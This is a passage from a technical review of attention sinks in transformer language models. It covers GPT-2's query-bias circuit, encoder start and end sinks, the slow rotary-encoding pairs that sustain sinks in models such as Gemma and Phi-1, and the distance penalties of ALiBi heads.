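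An invented head with two dimensions shows how strong this shift can be. Let $b_Q=(3,0)$, and let the keys of tokens 1 and 2, without $b_K$, be $(2,\,0.2)$ and $(-0.5,\,1)$. The shifts are $\Delta_1=6$ and $\Delta_2=-1.5$. Two queries with opposite contents are $(0.5,\,1)$ and $(-0.5,\,-1)$. Without the query bias, the first gives token 1 about 58% of its attention and the second gives it 42%. With the bias, both give it more than 99%.

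In GPT-2 small, the first position has a far larger shift than other positions across heads in most of the deeper layers. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel measured the shift in layers 4 to 11 because sinks are weaker in the first three layers and the last one.

The cancellation also explains an odd observation in *The Curious Case of the BOS Token* (Dial, 2025), which studies the same model. In one head, the first token's logit became negative only when Dial included $b_K$. Because $b_K$ lowers every token's logit by the same amount, it leaves the attention unchanged and doesn't weaken the sink, even though the first token's logit becomes negative.

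### How the first position vector becomes a few large coordinates

To explain why $\Delta_1$ is so large, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel define an "effective positional encoding", which combines a position vector with what the first layer's MLP makes of it:

$$\tilde p_i = p_i + \mathrm{MLP}_1(p_i)$$

An MLP isn't linear, so its output for a position vector alone could differ from what that vector adds when a word embedding is also present. They therefore computed the first MLP's output for each token with and without its position vector and compared the difference with $\tilde p_i$. The median cosine similarity was above 0.82 at every position and above 0.99 at position 1.

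That test leaves out the first layer's attention and normalisation. With both included, the median similarity at position 1 was 0.76, so the direction of $\tilde p_1$ accounts for about 58% of the squared length of what $p_1$ adds ($0.76^2\approx 0.58$). This makes $\tilde p_1$ a good but incomplete description of what the first layer does with $p_1$.

Most coordinates of $\tilde p_1$ are close to zero, but numbers 138, 378 and 447 are each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. These are the coordinates of GPT-2's massive activations. They affect the shift through three rows of $W_K$. If $w_c$ is row $c$, then

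$$\Delta_1 \approx \sum_{c\in\{138,\,378,\,447\}} x_{1,c}\,\big(b_Q\cdot w_c\big)$$

The sum is large only if the query bias aligns with these rows, and in the trained model it does. The products $b_Q\cdot w_c$ are systematically larger in magnitude at the three coordinates than elsewhere. The vector $\tilde p_1W_K$ points in nearly the same direction as $b_Q$, while the corresponding vectors for later positions point slightly or strongly away from it.

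Dial followed coordinate 447 through the network. It reaches about 3,000 at the first position, and the normalisation then divides it by roughly 100. We would expect this if one coordinate of a 768-dimensional vector dominates the rest, because the root mean square is then $3000/\sqrt{768}\approx 108$. Raising the normalised value slightly increased attention to the first token in 99.9% of the heads and positions that Dial checked from layer 4 onwards.

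Dial attributes the growth of this coordinate to "the MLP in layer 2" rather than to the first layer. Dial seems to count layers from zero, so this would be the third layer. The two accounts are compatible if the first MLP makes the coordinates stand out and a later one enlarges them, much as one layer in Llama 2 marks the first token and the next amplifies the mark. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel also noticed that later MLPs process the position vectors similarly, but describe the effect as weaker.

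### Ten tests on 300 texts

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel then tested the circuit by changing one part at a time. They used 100 film-review sentences, 100 mathematics problems and 100 programming tasks, each cut to 40 tokens. The table gives the attention from the second half of each text to position 1, averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11.

| Change | Attention to position 1 | Share of baseline |
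|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Replace $p_1$ with $p_2$ at position 1 | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Swap $\tilde p_1$ and $\tilde p_2$ after the first MLP | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Set $b_Q$ to zero in every layer | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| Skip every MLP | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Zero the three rows of $W_K$ | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Swap $p_1$ and $p_2$ after the first MLP | 0.557 | 99.0% |
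| Zero the BOS token's embedding | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| Zero three random rows of $W_K$ | 0.563 | 100% |

Uniform attention would give position 1 an average weight of 0.034 from these queries. Replacing $p_1$ therefore removes the sink completely, while zeroing the embedding of the token at that position has almost no effect. In GPT-2, the sink depends on the position vector and very little on which token is there.

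The first result also shows that the causal mask's effect on the first token isn't enough to create a sink in GPT-2, although it is enough in several rotary models. With $p_2$ in place of $p_1$, the first token still attends only to itself and its values are still unmixed. The position vector was available in every training sequence, so GPT-2 never had to learn to use the mask instead. Models trained with a BOS token in every sequence come to depend on that token in the same way.

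The other parts of the circuit matter less than the position vector. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel call every component necessary, but without the query bias the first token still receives over seven times its share under uniform attention. If a query at position 30 gives all other tokens the same logit, the first token needs a logit lead of about 3.6 to receive 56% of the attention, as it does with the query bias, and about 2.3 to receive 25%, as it does without it. On this rough estimate, the query bias supplies a little over a third of the lead.

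The rest may come from the first of the four terms. Dial found that the residual streams at two later positions of a short sentence were surprisingly similar, with cosines above 0.5. If all the $x_i$ share a component, $x_iW_Q$ contains a nearly constant vector, which can have the same effect as $b_Q$. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel leave the search for such secondary contributors to future work.

Zeroing the three rows of $W_K$ leaves even more of the sink, nearly two thirds. The massive coordinates could still play a large part, because a shift matters only relative to the shifts of other tokens. Without those rows, little remains of the first token's key except $b_K$, so $\Delta_1$ should fall to roughly zero. The position vectors of later tokens push their shifts below zero, so the first token would still have the advantage. If this explanation is right, zeroing the three rows and $b_Q$ together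 should remove much more of the sink than either change alone.

Skipping every MLP is the hardest test to interpret because it disables far more than the first layer's treatment of $p_1$. A model without its MLPs can hardly process language.

### Two swaps with opposite results

In one of these tests, swapping $p_1$ and $p_2$ has no effect. Gu and colleagues also exchanged position vectors in the much larger GPT2-XL, which moved the sink. They also replaced $p_1$ with a later vector $p_t$ without putting $p_1$ anywhere else. The table gives sink rates. The unmodified model's rate of 62.28% matches its result on texts of one repeated token, so they apparently used such texts here.

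| Position $t$ | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ replaced with $p_t$: rate at position 1 | 0.20% | 2.36% | 7.73% | 10.63% | 10.97% |
| $p_1$ and $p_t$ swapped: rate at position 1 | 1.44% | 3.73% | 6.78% | 8.95% | 9.42% |
| $p_1$ and $p_t$ swapped: rate at position $t$ | 57.63% | 54.48% | 52.81% | 51.70% | 51.13% |

Most of the sink moves with $p_1$ to its new position, even though the token there can attend to earlier tokens. A small sink remains at position 1 when the vector that replaces $p_1$ there comes from much later in the text. Gu and colleagues don't explain this remaining sink, which could mean that some heads in GPT2-XL use the causal mask.

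The two swaps act at different points in the network. Gu and colleagues exchanged the vectors at the input. The first MLP then received $p_1$ at position $t$, so it presumably wrote the large coordinates there, and later layers found the sink's key at position $t$. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel made their exchange after the first MLP. If $m_j$ is its output at position $j$ and $\hat u_j$ is a vector of length 1 in the direction of $p_j$, their swap is

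$$m_1 \leftarrow m_1 - \alpha\,\hat u_1 + \alpha\,\hat u_2, \qquad m_2 \leftarrow m_2 + \alpha\,\hat u_1 - \alpha\,\hat u_2, \qquad \alpha = m_1\cdot\hat u_1$$

Position 1 already has the large coordinates by this stage, and swapping the raw directions leaves most of them there. When $\hat u_j$ points along $\tilde p_j$ instead, the same formula removes the large coordinates from position 1, and attention to that position falls to 0.035.

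One weakness of the comparison is that the size of each swap depends on $\alpha$. If the MLP's output at position 1 has only a small component along $p_1$, the raw swap changes very little, and its null result would be unsurprising. The two studies agree more directly on the tests they share. Replacing $p_1$ at the input with $p_2$ in GPT-2 small, or with $p_5$ in GPT2-XL, almost eliminates the sink.

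Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel also state that transplanting the processed vector transfers the sink to another position, but their table covers only position 1. The clearest measurements of a sink moving to a new position therefore come from GPT2-XL.

### Other models do without each part

No part of this circuit is essential to attention sinks in general. The small models of Gu and colleagues, including the version with learned position vectors, form sinks even though they follow the Llama design, which has no query bias. Such a model can get the effect of a query bias if one coordinate of the normalised residual stream has about the same value $c$ at every position. Each query then contains $c$ times the corresponding row of $W_Q$, which acts like a bias.

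Sinks can also form without the first-layer MLP. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel cite a 2025 study by Hong and Lee that found sinks in transformers without any MLPs, and the attention-only NoPE network of the previous section also had a sink. Position vectors aren't essential either, since NoPE models form sinks without them. *How Attention Sinks Emerge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a two-layer circuit that relies on the causal mask instead.

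Even GPT-2 can form its sink differently if its design changes. Dial trained a version in which a learned vector replaces the first token's residual stream after every MLP, so the MLPs no longer need to create the sink's key. The first token still received substantial attention, though its values stayed between −3 and 3 rather than reaching the thousands. The learned vectors were still sparse enough for normalisation to make a few coordinates stand out. Dial's ordinary GPT-2 runs became unstable after about 8 billion tokens, so the experiment can't show which design trains better.

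Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each head. Most attention went to the extra key, even in the first layer, where ordinary GPT-2 has only a weak sink. This addition also removed the massive activations, but an extra key and value fixed at zero didn't, and neither did a learned constant added to the head's output.

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel conclude that the sink serves a computational need and that training builds the sink from whatever components are available. The success of gates and unnormalised sigmoid attention suggests that this need arises only in softmax heads that have no other way to switch off. Either way, as they warn, a method that weakens sinks by changing one component, such as the query bias, can work only in models whose sink circuit uses that component.

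### Start and end sinks in encoders

GPT-2 combines absolute position embeddings with a causal mask. BERT and XLM-RoBERTa are encoders, which have the embeddings without the mask. Their first token can attend to later tokens, so it can't be identified by unmixed values. It can still be identified by its position vector or by the special start token that these models always put there. The position of the closing separator or end token varies with the length of the text, so a model has to identify it mainly by its token embedding.

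Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, examined both models on Wikipedia sentences of 6 to 50 tokens. They looked for heads that specialise in one token and measured how concentrated attention was in each layer.

| | BERT-base | XLM-RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised heads in early layers | All on the start token | All on the start token |
| Specialised heads deeper in the network | All on the end token (middle layers) | All on the end token (late layers) |
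| Concentration, first layer | 32% | 28% |
| Concentration, middle layers | 72% | 75% |
| Concentration, last layer | 77% | 44% |

The sink thus moves from the start of the text to the end in deeper layers. This agrees with the heavy attention to separators that Clark and colleagues measured in BERT's layers 6 to 10. But the specialised heads are a minority (XLM-RoBERTa-large has 77), so "all" applies to only part of each model.

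The concentration figures also need some care, because Ruscio and colleagues count all weights above the 80th percentile as sinks. If concentration is the share of attention that these weights hold, it can't fall below about 20%, and the first layers are not far above that minimum. The measure doesn't require the large weights to fall on the start or end token either.

Ruscio and colleagues, who regard sinks as reference points for the model's representations, attribute the pair of sinks to absolute embeddings, because these mark positions throughout the text. GPT-2 is a counterexample, since it has the same kind of embedding but a single main sink at the start. The mask explains the difference better, because in a causal model no earlier token can attend to the last one. The encoders and decoders in this comparison differ in both their masks and their positional schemes, so the comparison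 can't establish that the embeddings are responsible.

Position vectors strongly affect the token vectors in encoders. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, found that coordinate 557 has the smallest value in 96.6% of BERT's token vectors. Among BERT's input position vectors and word embeddings, only the first position vector has an outlier at that coordinate.

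This resembles coordinate 447 in GPT-2, but in BERT the outlier spreads to nearly every token after the first normalisation, whereas GPT-2's massive activation stays at the first token. Luo and colleagues trace the spread to the normalisation's learned parameters, which are the same for all tokens and unusually large at this coordinate. An outlier that almost all tokens share can't by itself determine which token a head uses as a sink.

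Luo and colleagues also trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, with and without position embeddings. The model without them had no outliers, but it also predicted words poorly, with a perplexity of 354.0 compared with 4.3 for the model that had them. An encoder can't detect word order without a causal mask or position vectors. The result is weak evidence that the outliers encode position, since the failed training could also have prevented them.

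It is unclear why the sink moves to the end token in deeper layers. A simple classifier could predict a token's position almost perfectly from the lowest three layers of BERT and RoBERTa, but its accuracy fell in higher layers. A start sink that relied on $p_1$ might therefore weaken with depth, while the end token's embedding would still identify it. But the start token also has its own embedding, which should identify it without $p_1$. Swapping the position vectors in BERT, as Gu and colleagues did in GPT2-XL, would show whether the start sink depends on $p_1$ or on the start token's embedding.

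Encoders also depend on their sinks. *Does RoBERTa Perform Better than BERT in Continual Learning* (2024) trained BERT and RoBERTa on 3,000 sentence pairs to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. Without attention to common sink tokens, accuracy fell from 69.2% to 61.8% in BERT and from 76.1% to 49.9% in RoBERTa.

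## What rotary encoding does to the sink

Llama and Mistral models use rotary encoding and have first-token sink rates above 90%, even though rotary encoding seems to make a sink difficult to form. A sink has to receive attention from queries at every later position, but rotary encoding changes the dot product of a query and a key as the distance between them grows. In a pair of coordinates that turns by $\omega_r$ radians per token, the contribution to the dot product follows a cosine of the distance, so a pair that raises the first token's attention score at one query position can lower it at another.

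### Pairs that hardly turn

The pairs turn at very different speeds, and the slowest barely turn over a text of ordinary length. The table shows the rotation, in radians, of three of the 64 pairs in a head of dimension 128. A full turn is 6.28 radians.

| Pair | Base 10,000, after 2,000 tokens | Base 10,000, after 50,000 tokens | Base 500,000, after 2,000 tokens | Base 500,000, after 50,000 tokens |
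|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fastest) | 2,000 | 50,000 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 33 | 20 | 500 | 2.8 | 71 |
| 64 (slowest) | 0.23 | 5.8 | 0.005 | 0.12 |

With the standard base of 10,000, a query and key that start out aligned in the slowest pair still have a cosine of 0.97 when they are 2,000 tokens apart. Over that distance, the fastest pair has completed 318 turns. The slowest pair's cosine falls to −1 at about 27,000 tokens and is back up to 0.87 at 50,000, where the pair has nearly completed a turn. With a base of 500,000, which Llama 3 uses, the cosine at 50,000 tokens is 0.99.

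A pair can favour the first token at every distance up to $T$ only if it makes less than half a turn over that distance, meaning $\omega_r < \pi/T$. With base 10,000, 14 of the 64 pairs are slow enough for Llama 2's context of 4,096 tokens, but none is slow enough for contexts longer than about 27,000 tokens. With base 500,000, 12 pairs are still slow enough at 128,000 tokens.

The cosine also depends on the starting angle between the query and key. Over 8,000 tokens, the slowest pair with base 10,000 turns by 0.92 radians. If the query and key start aligned, the cosine falls to 0.60. If the query instead starts 0.46 radians before the key and ends 0.46 radians past it, the cosine never falls below 0.90.

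*Round and Round We Go!* (Barbero et al.) shows that how attention changes with distance under rotary encoding depends on the query and key vectors. If the two start out aligned in every pair of dimensions, their dot product decays with distance, as researchers often say of rotary encoding in general. This decay would weaken a sink at the far end of the text. For random vectors, however, the expected dot product is zero at every distance, and for any query and any chosen distance, some key makes attention peak at that distance. A trained head can therefore prefer near tokens, far tokens or neither.

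### The slow pair in Gemma's apostrophe head

Trained models rely on the slow pairs. Barbero and colleagues found that queries and keys in Gemma 7B have the largest norms in the slowest pairs at every layer, often in narrow bands of one or two pairs. Value vectors, which the model doesn't rotate, show no such pattern. Llama 3.1 8B has similar bands. They begin at pairs that turn by about 0.0003 radians per token, compared with 0.0006 in Gemma, although Llama's base is 50 times larger. A pair's speed therefore seems to matter more than its rank from fastest to slowest.

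A slow pair can carry any information that should not depend on distance, so the bands alone don't show that slow pairs serve the sink. The apostrophe head described earlier shows a direct link between the two. One of its slowest pairs, number 119 of 128, turns by only 1.64 radians over Gemma's 8,000-token context. In this pair, every token except the BOS token has roughly the same query, (−4.1, 11.3), and roughly the same key, (11.2, −3.5). The BOS token's key is (−2.5, 1.3). The common query's dot product is 24.9 with the BOS key and −85.5 with an ordinary key.

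After division by $\sqrt{256}=16$, the BOS token's lead over an ordinary token is 6.9 in the logit, which multiplies its relative weight by about 1,000. Most of this lead comes from the negative score of ordinary tokens, since the BOS token's key is short. Summed over all pairs, the BOS token's logit is about 2, and most other tokens have logits between 0 and −12. An apostrophe just before the current token has a logit of about 7. The head detects that apostrophe with its fastest-rotating pairs, which can distinguish adjacent positions.

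These dot products come from short texts, where the slow pair has hardly turned. Applying the rotation to the published vectors shows what would happen at longer distances:

| Distance from query to key | 1 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product with the BOS key | 24.9 | 32.0 | 33.8 | 21.1 | −28.0 |
| Dot product with an ordinary key | −85.5 | −123.2 | −140.4 | −105.8 | 100.7 |

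The query starts 43 degrees to one side of the BOS key and ends 52 degrees to the other side at 8,000 tokens. This is close to the best possible arrangement for a pair of this speed, and it keeps the BOS token's score from this pair well above those of ordinary tokens throughout the context. At 16,000 tokens the signs have reversed, and ordinary tokens near the start of the text would score higher than the BOS token in this pair.

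Barbero and colleagues prove a general version of this failure. A head with a single rotating pair can't keep nearly all its attention on one chosen token in an arbitrarily long text, because the rotation eventually comes as close as we like to any angle. A larger base postpones the problem. Their own proposal, p-RoPE, removes it from some pairs by not rotating the slowest ones at all. They trained Gemma models with 2 billion parameters on Wikipedia text, using a context of 8,000 tokens:

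| Scheme | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Standard rotary encoding | 4.463 |
| Base raised to 500,000 | 4.449 |
| Slowest quarter of pairs not rotated | 4.441 |
| Fastest quarter of pairs not rotated | 4.459 |
| Slowest three quarters not rotated | 4.530 |
| No rotation (NoPE) | 4.859 |

The first four rows differ little, and on a second dataset the standard scheme and p-RoPE performed almost equally well. The model evidently doesn't need its slowest pairs to rotate. These experiments did not measure sinks, but a pair that never rotates could give the first token the same advantage at any distance.

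### Outliers in the slow pairs

In *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, Jonasson (2025) found the same arrangement in other models and worked out which pairs can produce it. A "rotary offset feature" is a pair whose average query and average key have a lower dot product at every nonzero distance up to the context length $T$ than at distance zero. Such a pair lowers the logits of distant ordinary tokens.

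Two conditions follow. The pair must not complete a turn within the context, because the dot product would then return to its starting value, so $\omega_r < 2\pi/T$. The other condition concerns the angle $\phi$ from query to key, measured in the direction of rotation. The dot product has to fall at first, which requires $\phi>\pi$. It keeps falling until the query points directly away from the key and then rises symmetrically, so the total turn can be at most twice the initial gap:

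$$\omega_r T \le 2(\phi-\pi) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \phi \ge \pi + \frac{\omega_r T}{2}$$

Gemma's apostrophe head meets this condition. Its ordinary keys have an angle of about 4.06 radians, and the minimum for that pair is 3.96.

Jonasson then counted outliers, defined as pairs in which a head's average key is longer than 6:

| Model | Context length | Pairs slow enough to qualify | Outliers among those pairs | Outliers that meet the angle condition |
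|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 31% | 97% | 88% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 28% | 95% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 163,840 | 28% | 92% | 66% |

Nearly all the outliers are in the slowest third of the pairs, even though the context lengths differ by a factor of 80. Many of the outliers that miss the angle condition do so by less than 0.1 radians.

In one Phi-1 head that Jonasson examined, the largest outlier is a pair that turns by 0.001 radians per token. Only two of more than 800 tokens have keys with a positive dot product in this pair: the end-of-text marker at the start and the first line break, about 200 tokens later. Both are sinks, and their keys are short in this pair, like the BOS key in Gemma.

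The same slow pair also prevents unwanted attention to distant tokens. The head's faster pairs favour the nearest few tokens, but their sum peaks again at certain longer distances, where the slow pair lowers the logits. Within about 50 tokens, the slow pair shifts all ordinary logits by nearly the same amount, so it barely changes how those tokens share attention.

Half of the coordinates in each Phi-1 head don't rotate. They would be an obvious place for a sink and may contribute as well, but Jonasson left them out of the analysis. The detailed evidence connecting slow pairs with sinks comes from one head in Gemma and one in Phi-1. Neither study removed the slow pairs throughout a model and measured the sink rate.

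### The reference-frame theory and the unrotated first token

The slow pairs explain how a rotary model keeps a sink at long distances, but not why the sink is at the first token. Ruscio and colleagues argue in *What are you sinking?* (2025) that rotary encoding itself favours that position.

Their theory starts from the fact that attention compares vectors by their angles. They argue that the model needs a reference frame to keep these comparisons consistent. The frame consists of the space of representations, a set of reference points in it, and a map that relates every representation to those points. Sinks are the reference points. In "The cat chased the mouse", both "cat" and "mouse" attend to the BOS token, so the model can relate them through a common origin. The softmax encourages this because it divides a fixed total of attention among tokens, and a few shared points can receive most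 of it.

One paper distinguishes three kinds of reference frame and links each to a positional scheme. Standard rotary encoding, as in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, leads to a centralised frame with one reference point. Scaled rotary encoding leads to a distributed frame with several reference points. Absolute embeddings in encoders lead to a bidirectional frame, with one reference point at each end of the text.

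The theory is difficult to test against the no-op account, since both predict that removing a sink damages the model. It also does not easily explain why many sinks have short value vectors, because a token that attends to such a sink receives almost no information about its relation to the reference point. Ruscio and colleagues present the early formation of sinks as further support, but their measure of sink concentration changed by at most 0.0013 over the first eight training steps of four Pythia models. Gu and colleagues saw sinks only after about 1,000 steps.

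Most software counts positions from zero, so the first token's rotation matrix is the identity and rotary encoding leaves its key unchanged. Ruscio and colleagues call this a computational advantage and say that later queries keep a higher cosine similarity with this key than with others.

The objection is that only relative rotation affects a logit. If we add the same number $\Delta$ to every position,

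$$(q_iR_{i+\Delta})\cdot(k_jR_{j+\Delta}) = (q_iR_i)\cdot(k_jR_j)$$

and every dot product stays the same. The first token now has a rotated key, yet the model computes exactly what it did before. Whether the first position has number 0, 1 or 1,000 is only a convention. What does affect the logit is the rotation between query and key, and for any given query this is larger for the first token than for any other.

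Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Precision Meets Position*, tested this invariance on LLaMA-2-7B, using 50 texts of 4,096 tokens and shifts of up to 2,000 positions. With 32-bit numbers, shifting the positions had no effect. With BFloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, attention changed slightly, mostly at the first token. The difference in the first token's logits was larger in longer texts.

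Rounding thus makes attention in a rotary model depend somewhat on absolute position, but this doesn't show that the unrotated position attracts the sink. Because attention weights sum to one, any change in a sink's weight requires an equal and opposite change in the combined weight of the other tokens. The token with most of the attention will therefore tend to change the most, whatever made it a sink.

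The effect may still matter in training. Wang and colleagues trained models on windows of 128,000 tokens that held several documents, with attention blocked between them. Restarting the position count at each document improved results on a long-context benchmark, although in exact arithmetic this would be equivalent to counting continuously through the window. They suggest that the model learns better when a document's first token always has the same position number, but say this needs further testing.

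### A random position for the first key

Kiya and colleagues tested the role of the first token's rotation in five models. They rotated its key as if it stood at a random position between 2 and 64, and left everything else unchanged. The texts were 64 tokens long and had no BOS token.

| Model | First-token sink rate, unchanged | First-token sink rate, random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.1% | 92.7% |
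| Llama-3.2-3B | 92.2% | 91.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 81.7% | 79.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 73.4% | 75.5% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3.4% | 15.3% |

The sink survived when the unrotated key was given an arbitrary rotation, in all four models that had a strong sink. In Mistral, whose sink depends on the BOS token, the sink rate rose for reasons that remain unclear. If the sink existed mainly because that key is unrotated, rotating the key should have weakened the sink considerably.

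The frequency argument predicts the same result. Moving the key by 63 positions rotates the slowest pair in Llama-2-7B by only 0.007 radians but puts the fastest pair at an essentially random angle. The test therefore shows that the sink doesn't depend on the fast pairs, but it barely rotates the slow ones. A shift of several thousand positions would test the slow pairs better.

Kiya and colleagues also acknowledge that they changed only the key. They did not examine effects on the query side or interactions between queries and keys, so they do not rule out every contribution from rotary encoding. The intervention also leaves the first token's vector unchanged in every layer, including whatever mark the causal mask has produced.

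### Does scaled rotation spread the sink?

Developers sometimes slow the rotation to help a model handle longer texts. One method, NTK-aware scaling, adjusts the frequencies so that long distances produce angles the model has already seen. Ruscio and colleagues describe it as multiplying the rotation angles by a factor below 1, and say Qwen 2.5 and Phi-2 use it. In their account, the first token loses much of its advantage, and several tokens share its role.

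Scaled rotation still depends only on distance, so it gives no position a special status. Slower rotation should make it easier for one sink to attract distant queries. Slowing the rotation to zero would produce a NoPE model, and NoPE models form strong first-token sinks. In the hybrid models of Yang and colleagues, slowing the rotation increased attention to the first ten tokens in the rotary layers.

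The evidence for several sinks comes mainly from a count of heads that specialise in one token:

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised heads | 120 | 7 |
| Their preferred token | Start token (100%) | Comma (65.4%) |
| Average number of reference tokens | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| Highest sink concentration in any layer | 96.4% | 85.8% |

Qwen 2.5 doesn't add a BOS token, so its first token differs from text to text. If the count groups tokens by identity, it will miss a head that always attends to the first position. All seven specialised Qwen heads are in the first layer, where a model without a BOS token can't yet have marked the first position. The preference for commas is therefore weak evidence about the deeper layers, where most sinks form.

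In Qwen2.5-3B, sink concentration is 40% in the earliest layers but about 78% in the middle and late ones, with a peak of 92%. In Llama-3.2-3B, it is 80% in the middle layers and 88% in the late ones. The two models look much more alike beyond the first few layers, although, as with the encoders, this measure can't distinguish one sink from several.

In a later paper, from June 2026, Ruscio and colleagues measured attention to the first position in Qwen-2.5-3B on texts of 256 tokens, again without a BOS token. In one early layer, the strongest head gave that position 99.1% of its attention on average, and the strongest heads in two later layers gave it 96.3% and 94.6%. They describe the first position as a default sink, used when no earlier token competes for the role.

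Other heads could still have sinks elsewhere. But in Kiya and colleagues' test, which covers all heads, the related Qwen2-7B has a first-token sink rate of 81.7%. Together, the results contradict the idea that Qwen models lack a dominant first-position sink. To find out whether scaling has its own effect, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in their rotation speeds and compare the sink rate at every position.

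### How absolute position reaches rotary heads

Attention patterns in rotary models vary with absolute position, although a rotary head's logits would depend only on the two tokens and the distance between them if queries and keys contained no positional information. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio and colleagues identify two sources of this variation.

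One is the denominator of the softmax. If the logit at distance $d$ is $f(d)$ for every token, the attention weight is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{\sum_{d=0}^{i-1} e^{f(d)}}$$

The sum has $i$ terms, so the same logit can give different weights at different positions. If all logits are equal, each weight is $1/i$, as in the counting head of a NoPE model. If $f$ falls quickly with distance, the sum soon stops growing and this effect fades.

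The other source is the residual stream, especially the first token's state. Later heads can use this state as a reference point because it depends only on the first token's embedding.

Two regressions measured the effect of absolute position on each head's logits. The first used only the distance between query and key, fitting a separate value for each distance. The second added the positions of the query and the key as predictors. The table gives the resulting increase in explained variance, averaged across heads, first in the unmodified models and then with the causal mask or the rotation removed.

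| Model | Unmodified | Without causal mask | Without rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0143 | 0.0051 | 0.0413 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.0153 | 0.0014 | 0.0496 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.0182 | 0.0022 | 0.0391 |

Absolute position explains less than 2% of the variance on average, though up to 24% in one Mistral head. Removing the rotation raised the figure two- to threefold, which suggests that rotation normally obscures positional information in the residual stream. Without a causal mask, every softmax denominator covers the whole text, so Ruscio and colleagues attribute whatever remains after removing the mask to the residual stream and whatever disappears to the denominator.

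The resulting shares depend heavily on how one averages:

| Share assigned to the residual stream | All heads together | First five queries only | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 39% | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 9% | 20% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 12% | 51% | 66% |

Qwen has the lowest share in every column, and Ruscio and colleagues attribute this to scaled rotation. The missing BOS token could also be responsible, since without it Qwen's first token has a different state in each text. Among the Llama models, the share in the first column rises from 18% at 1 billion parameters to 35% at 3 billion and 36% at 8 billion.

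The two sources are harder to separate than these percentages suggest. Removing the mask also lets the first token attend to later ones, so its state is no longer a fixed function of its embedding. It also removes any other positional information that the mask had written into the residual stream, and the calculation attributes this loss to the denominator. The paper's formula predicts logits, which a head computes before it divides by the denominator, so only denominators in earlier layers can affect them, through the residual stream. Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge that removing the mask changes the activations and that adding the two parts is an approximation.

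*Behind RoPE* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the causal mask creates position-dependent logits even in a transformer without learned parameters, MLPs or positional encoding. Suppose all input vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The first layer mixes later tokens more than earlier ones, so after normalisation a query at position 10 in the second layer has a dot product of 0.068 with the first token and 0.106 with the ninth.

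The mask alone therefore slightly favours recent tokens and gives the first token the lowest logit. A model has to learn query and key matrices that reverse this bias and favour the first token. Kim and colleagues also found that the mask distorts the relative pattern of rotary encoding in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B.

The sink probably accounts for some of the effect of absolute position that Ruscio and colleagues measured. If a head gives the first token a high logit from every query, its logits no longer depend only on distance. The first token takes part in a third of all query-key pairs among the first five positions, but in fewer than one in 200 pairs when the query is beyond position 200. In Llama-3.2-3B, the measured effect of absolute position also falls, from 0.296 for the first five queries to 0.032 for positions 13 to 25 and 0.003 at the end of the text.

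To test the first token's role, Ruscio and colleagues removed the causal mask in Llama-3.2-3B and then replaced the BOS embedding with that of a random token. The replacement lowered the figure for the first five queries by 40%. Replacing the first token's state in layer 11 with an average from the middle of the text lowered it by 22%, but doing so in every layer raised it by 28%. They attribute the rise to the replacement differing from text to text, whereas the BOS token's state is normally constant.

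Another experiment tested whether specific heads spread absolute position through the network. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing the 52 heads that attend most to the first token reduced the average effect by 8%, while zeroing 52 random heads reduced it by 17%. Sink heads therefore don't seem to be the main way absolute position spreads, as we would expect if most of them write very little into the residual stream.

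## What ALiBi's distance penalty does to the sink

ALiBi's penalty grows with distance, so the first token always gets the largest one. ALiBi models still form first-token sinks, about as often as rotary models in Gu and colleagues' comparison. The size of the penalty varies greatly between heads, so one head can easily attend to a sink that is too distant for another.

### How far each head can reach

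In a layer with 16 heads, the slopes run from $2^{-0.5}\approx 0.71$ in the first head to $2^{-8}\approx 0.0039$ in the last. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021), the paper that introduced ALiBi, fixes the slopes before training, so a head can't learn a gentler one. It can offset the penalty only by learning queries and keys that give the first token a higher logit before the penalty is applied.

Let $a$ be the first token's lead over the other tokens before the penalty, and suppose the others all have equal logits. From a distance $d$, the first token then receives half of the attention if

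$$a = m\,d + \ln \sum_{r=0}^{d-1} e^{-mr}$$

The first term offsets the penalty on the first token. The second term is the competition from nearer tokens, which ALiBi also penalises.

| Head (of 16) | Slope | Penalty at distance 500 | Lead needed at distance 500 | Farthest distance for a lead of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7071 | 353.6 | 354.2 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 125 | 126.5 | 42 |
| 8 | 0.0625 | 31.3 | 34.1 | 147 |
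| 10 | 0.0313 | 15.6 | 19.1 | 273 |
| 12 | 0.0156 | 7.8 | 12.0 | 501 |
| 14 | 0.0078 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 914 |
| 16 | 0.0039 | 2.0 | 7.3 | 1,652 |

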